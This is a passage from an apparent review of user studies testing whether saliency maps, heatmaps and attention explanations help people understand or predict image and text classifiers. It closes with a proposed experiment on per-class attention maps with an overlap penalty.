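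The workers were right 44 percent of the time with guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change with the class, and 61 percent of the time when it was combined with Grad-CAM. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution, a similar pixel-level method, raised accuracy from 53 to 61 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent, and so does a method that ignores the class if workers name the same object both times. If workers recognised the class in some cases and guessed in the rest, 61 percent means they recognised it in only about 22 percent.

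The task was also easier than telling two breeds apart in an image of one dog, because the two objects were in different places. The test doesn't measure faithfulness, since a program that drew a box around the right object without using the network would score very well.

### Maps that people prefer

Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Bounded logit attention*, added a small module to an image classifier that learns which places in the feature map to keep, so that the classifier averages only those places. They showed 62 volunteers photographs of cats, dogs or birds, each with a map from this method and a class activation map. The volunteers were told that the maps came from two systems that had chosen the same class, and were asked which system "behaves more reasonably". They chose the new method 71 percent of the time and the class activation map 14 percent of the time,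 and otherwise found the two equally reasonable.

The new method's module computes only one mask per image, so the mask is class-agnostic. When people preferred it by five to one, they were therefore choosing a class-agnostic map over a class-specific one. The masks they preferred were not consistently more faithful to the classifier. Baumhauer and colleagues measured how well both kinds of map agreed with LIME's scores for the original classifier. On birds, the new masks agreed much better than class activation maps did (0.37 against 0.08, where 1 is perfect), but on cats and dogs they agreed less well (0.37 against 0.47).

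When volunteers compared the real map with a mask from a different photograph, 79 percent chose the real map and 6 percent chose the mask. This shows they checked whether the map fitted the animal, which they could do without knowing anything about the classifier.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi kept the explanation method fixed and changed the training. They trained each network in three ways: normally, on images altered slightly to fool it (adversarial training), and on such images with an added step that smooths the feature maps. They then showed gradient maps for 20 small images, one map from each network, to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

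| | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, clothing images | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness, clothing images | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

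Faithfulness scores, from a form of deletion test where higher is better, hardly changed. Trust rose by a full point, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about ten points. The adversarially trained networks resist attacks far better, but a heatmap doesn't show that. Students commented on how the maps looked, calling the normal ones too noisy and praising the smoothed ones for matching the object. The study used only maps for the predicted class and had no overlap penalty, so it can't show whether people would prefer maps that separate classes.

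People's preferences are weak evidence because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. People will favor a map that covers what they would have looked at themselves. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) cites studies in which heatmaps raised people's trust without improving their work with the model, and one in which the method with higher ratings led to worse performance.

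### Predicting what the model will do

Prediction is a stricter test because people's answers are checked against the model's actual output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested prediction with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. The network could assign several of 20 labels to the same photograph. For each of 14 test photographs, participants studied 12 similar photographs with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would detect a cat (in half of the test) or a horse (in the other half). Half of the participants also saw a heatmap for that class beside each example. Nobody saw a heatmap for the test photograph, so the heatmaps could not reveal the answer.

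Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. Showing the network's class scores made no significant difference. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times by mistake, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71 percent, well above either group's average.

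The gain seems to have come from images the network got wrong. Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4 percent on correct detections, 46.9 percent on false alarms and 36.7 percent on missed animals. The paper's conclusion instead gives 49.2 percent for false alarms and 43.8 percent for missed animals. These figures probably describe only the participants with heatmaps, because together with 79 percent on correct detections they give that group's average of 60.7. If so, heatmaps raised accuracy from about 30 to 44 percent on missed animals and from about 45 to 49 percent on false alarms, and barely changed it where the network was right. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't allow firm conclusions about each kind of result separately.

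Heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When asked which features the network responds to, participants with heatmaps mostly named parts that a map can highlight, such as legs or ears. These made up 84 percent of the features they named, compared with 55 percent for participants without heatmaps. But even if people know that the legs mattered in one photograph, they can't infer from that how far the score would fall without legs in another.

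The researchers chose photographs with several labels so that maps could show which parts support one label and which support another. But each participant saw maps for only the class in question. The maps were made with relevance propagation, a family of methods, many of which Sixt and colleagues found to produce maps that hardly change with the class. The study tested what one heatmap adds, but not what a second one for a competing class would add.

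Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, found no benefit from heatmaps. The five methods they call attention are heatmap methods, including class activation maps, Grad-CAM and LIME, rather than attention weights. They divided 180 people from a university's psychology pool into nine groups, one without explanations and one for each of eight methods. Participants became familiar with a VGG-16 that recognises bird species, then predicted which images it would classify correctly.

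None of the five heatmap groups differed significantly from the group without explanations. Two other methods did significantly better. One reports how much a concept such as stripes matters to a class, and the other shows what change to the image would change the predicted class. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. With about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found.

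The second method, which succeeded, directly explains why the model chose one class and not another. People may benefit from this comparison even when a heatmap for one class doesn't help them. But the methods also differ in many other ways, and Akula and Zhu didn't include a contrastive heatmap.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to measure how much any heatmap could help. They recruited 43 people with machine learning experience for two tasks about networks that detect trains and buses. In the first, participants saw a photograph, the network's answer and a copy of the photograph with a rectangle blurred, and predicted whether the network's answer would change for the copy. In the second, they judged which of two networks was better.

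Some participants saw heatmaps only with the 32 practice examples, and others also saw them with the questions. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), or artificial "oracle" maps that the researchers designed to point to the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Maps shown | Effect of blurring | Better network |
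|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 67.8 |
| SmoothGrad, practice only | 65.3 | 80.0 |
| Grad-CAM, practice only | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| Oracle, practice only | 54.2 | 72.2 |
| SmoothGrad, practice and questions | 63.3 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM, practice and questions | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| Oracle, practice and questions | 68.1 | 75.6 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no row differs significantly from the first. Each row is based on about six people and has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the study could detect only very large effects. The difference closest to significance was on the second task, where SmoothGrad did worse than the first row (p = 0.010, threshold 0.0083).

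Participants' written descriptions suggest that heatmaps can distract people. When the network detected no train or bus, blurring did not change its answer. In the group without heatmaps, 83 percent mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5 percent of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Some participants in the Grad-CAM group instead proposed elaborate theories, such as that the network looks for streaks of similar colour.

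Which examples people study may matter as much as the maps. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) uses a person's labels for some images to estimate which visual concepts they use to tell classes apart. It then picks examples that the person would probably get wrong and shows them with heatmaps. In a study with 100 people, this improved their predictions of the model significantly more than an earlier method for choosing examples did. In simulations, the artificial users confused similar classes, such as two species of auklet. A map that separates classes should be most useful in these cases.

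### Choosing and repairing models

In the Grad-CAM study, 54 workers also rated which of two networks was more reliable, VGG-16 or the less accurate AlexNet. Both had classified the image correctly, so only the maps differed. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favour VGG-16, the average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 when it was combined with Grad-CAM. Workers thus favoured the better network even with maps that ignore the class, and adding class-specific information raised the average by only 0.27.

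Akula and Zhu tried a similar test with three networks and got a different result. People ranked the networks no better with the heatmaps than with no explanation. The maps in the earlier experiment contained fine pixel-level detail, which may reveal a network's quality in a way that coarse heatmaps don't. That experiment also had no group without maps.

In Im and colleagues' second task, one network had learned from mislabelled images and detected cars instead of trains and buses. The oracle maps included a third picture showing the difference between the two networks' maps, and that difference always indicated the correct answer. Participants who saw it were still right only 75.6 percent of the time. They interpreted the maps in widely varying ways, although the researchers had drawn them by simple rules. But more of them noticed that one network was detecting cars (42 percent, against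 17 percent without maps). Contrastive maps also require readers to interpret a difference, so people may misread them too.

The strongest evidence that heatmaps help developers is an example without a control group. The Grad-CAM paper describes a network trained to tell doctors from nurses, which was 82 percent accurate on new images. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90 percent. The maps led them to the problem, but counting the men and women in the training images would also have revealed the imbalance.

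### Labelling texts with highlighted words

*Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) tests attention weights themselves with people. Employees of a data science consultancy each sorted 100 short texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, with some words highlighted in blue. The highlights came from one of four sources, chosen at random: a classifier's last-layer [CLS] attention averaged over its heads, LIME, SHAP or random numbers. The table gives the average response time and accuracy.

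| Task | [CLS] attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10.5 s, 96.1% | 10.8 s, 96.4% | 10.7 s, 95.4% | 11.2 s, 95.2% |
| Film genre, first pair | 9.1 s, 80.9% | 8.7 s, 79.1% | 8.7 s, 80.4% | 8.8 s, 79.9% |
| Film genre, second pair | 10.9 s, 85.9% | 11.3 s, 84.9% | 11.7 s, 80.0% | 12.3 s, 83.0% |

People were significantly faster with attention highlights than with random ones in two of the three tasks, by 0.7 and 1.4 seconds. The study had no condition without highlights, so part of this gain may come from random highlights slowing people down. The paper gives the number of participants as 100 in one place and 200 in another.

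LIME and SHAP explain the predicted class, and Bhan and colleagues kept only the words that supported it. Attention has no class index, yet it did about as well. But the design gave class-specific methods little chance to do better. The researchers used only texts the model had classified correctly, and many predictions were very confident, so few texts would have contained strong evidence for the other class. A text like "minister praises striker", where attention highlights both nouns, would have been a harder test. And since participants were labelling the texts, highlighting informative words could help them even if the model had ignored those words.

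### What 68 studies have in common

Müller's review of heatmaps for image classifiers covers 68 user studies from 52 publications. It includes only studies that measured people's performance, and leaves out ratings. Heatmaps sometimes improved performance, but they also commonly had no effect or even made it worse.

Heatmaps helped more often in studies that focused on the model, for example by asking people to predict its output, than in studies where people classified images with the model's help. The benefits were usually limited to cases where the model was wrong in the first kind of study, and to cases where it was right in the second.

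This pattern makes sense if people start by assuming that the model is right. When they are predicting its output, a map can then help only by suggesting that the model is wrong, as seems to have happened with the missed cats and horses. When they are classifying the image themselves, a map for a correct prediction helps them, but a map for a wrong prediction highlights the best evidence for the wrong class and may lead them to choose it. Adding a map for the strongest competing class could reduce that danger by showing them the evidence for the alternative.

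The choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect on the results, which suggests that a better map for each class may not help much. But comparing Grad-CAM with LIME doesn't isolate class specificity, since both are class-specific. Müller also found limited evidence on how the images affect the results. The review set out to examine image factors such as how similar the classes look, and separate maps should matter most when the classes look alike.

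### Machines in place of readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use models in place of human readers. *ALMANACS*, by Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), tests whether explanations help GPT-4 predict how two smaller language models answer yes-or-no questions on topics such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. For each new question, GPT-4 receives ten similar ones, each with the smaller model's probability of answering "yes" and an explanation of its answer. The new question comes without an explanation and may contain phrases that the examples lack.

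The attention explanation listed the 25 tokens with the largest last-layer weights. The average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other, with or without the list. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, did no better, with errors of 0.10 and 0.09. None of the four kinds of explanation reliably improved the predictions.

GPT-4 could use explanations that contained the right information. For an artificial model with five inputs, its error fell from 0.54 to 0.30 with a rough description of the model and to 0.16 with the model's exact weights. The rough description stated how much each input mattered and whether it pushed the answer toward "yes" or "no". The lists of tokens did not show direction, because attention weights have no sign and *ALMANACS* selected the tokens for integrated gradients by absolute value, which discards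 the sign. Since the lists left out the information about class, *ALMANACS* did not test whether class-specific word scores help.

Ten people each worked 40 hours and made predictions for part of the same test. Overall, no explanation clearly helped them either, though explanations based on important words helped with hiring decisions. GPT-4 predicted better than they did on almost every topic.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, found a large benefit from attention. A small "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a trained "teacher" from a limited number of examples. The explanation enters as an extra term in the student's loss, which pulls its attention map toward the teacher's. The teacher's map is

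$$\text{map} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_h\, s_h\Big)$$

where $s_h$ holds the average raw attention numbers that each position receives in head $h$, and $\lambda_h$ is the share of that head. The method learns these shares by checking how each change affects the student's agreement with the teacher on other examples, and most shares end up at zero. The table gives the percentage of new inputs on which student and teacher agree.

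| Explanation | 500 film reviews | 2,000 film reviews | 2,250 photographs | 9,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| Attention, equal shares | 83.0 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| Attention, learned shares | 91.5 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 86.0 |

The learned map helped far more on film reviews, which have two classes, than on photographs, which have 100.

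The two studies disagree mainly because GPT-4 and the student use the explanations differently. GPT-4 reads a list of words and has to work out what they imply for a new question. The student is trained until its own attention matches the map, which is closer to copying part of the teacher than to understanding it. The learned shares are also tuned to help this kind of student, whereas the lists weren't tuned for GPT-4. A person looking at a heatmap has to interpret it, as GPT-4 does with the lists, because people can't copy a network's attention heads.

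The studies agree that gradient explanations gave no reliable help, but neither tests separate maps for each class. In the student experiment, the learned shares are the same for every class, so a photograph gets one map whatever the label. The experiment's only test with people again measured preference. Three volunteers ranked the learned maps closest to how they would explain the decision.

### An experiment that would settle it

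None of the studies above compares how well people perform with and without an overlap penalty, or with shared and per-class attention. In the nearest comparisons, volunteers preferred one mask per image to class activation maps, and employees labelled texts about as fast with attention as with LIME. Neither group had to predict the model's output.

A direct test would use three networks that classify bird species. One has a single set of attention weights, one has separate weights for each species, and one has separate weights and an overlap penalty between the correct species and its strongest rival. They should share the same backbone and training images and be about equally accurate. Each participant works with one network:

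1. The participant studies 30 photographs with the network's first and second choice for each and, in some groups, a map for each of the two species.
2. The participant sees a new photograph with the same information.
3. The participant sees an altered copy without maps, in which one body part, such as the wing, comes from the second-choice species.
4. The participant predicts which of the two species the network will now choose.

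Running the altered copy through the network gives the correct answer. The researchers should choose the body parts from a fixed list rather than from the maps, so that no map has an advantage. The alteration should change the network's choice in half of the questions, so that a person who always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. This would avoid the problem with the cats and horses. The network should misclassify half of the original photographs, since those are the cases where maps seem to help people predict a model's output.

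For each network, one group of participants sees maps and another sees none. The group without maps is essential because an overlap penalty changes the network itself, which may make it easier to predict even without maps. Suppose participants' accuracy without maps is 58 percent for the network without the penalty and 63 percent for the one with it, and maps raise these figures to 62 and 72 percent. The two map groups differ by ten points, but the penalty increased the benefit of the maps by only five, from four points to nine. That increase should be the main outcome measure.

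Two more groups, one for each network with separate weights, would see the two maps with their labels swapped. If swapping the labels doesn't lower accuracy, participants were using the maps only to find the bird, and having a map for each class didn't help them. The network with shared weights needs no such group because its two maps are identical.

The experiment would have to be large. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If asking each person 40 questions reduced this to 10, an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between the gains from maps would require about 125 people in each of the eight groups, or 1,000 in all.

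Each trial could also ask whether the network will now choose some third species, to test for a drawback of the penalty. Blurring a feature that both species share can cause this switch, as with the sled dog's muzzle. If the penalty has removed that feature from one or both maps, participants who see those maps will probably miss the switch more often than those who see maps from the network without the penalty.

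Hospital coding would need a different task, because coders want to check a model's codes, not predict them. Each coder could review discharge summaries with codes that a model assigned, some of them wrong, and see one heatmap for the whole note, a separate heatmap for each code, or separate heatmaps from a model with an overlap penalty. The study would measure the share of wrong codes that coders catch and the share of correct codes that they reject. The second measure is especially important for the overlap penalty, because a coder who sees shared evidence highlighted for only one of two correct codes may reject the other.
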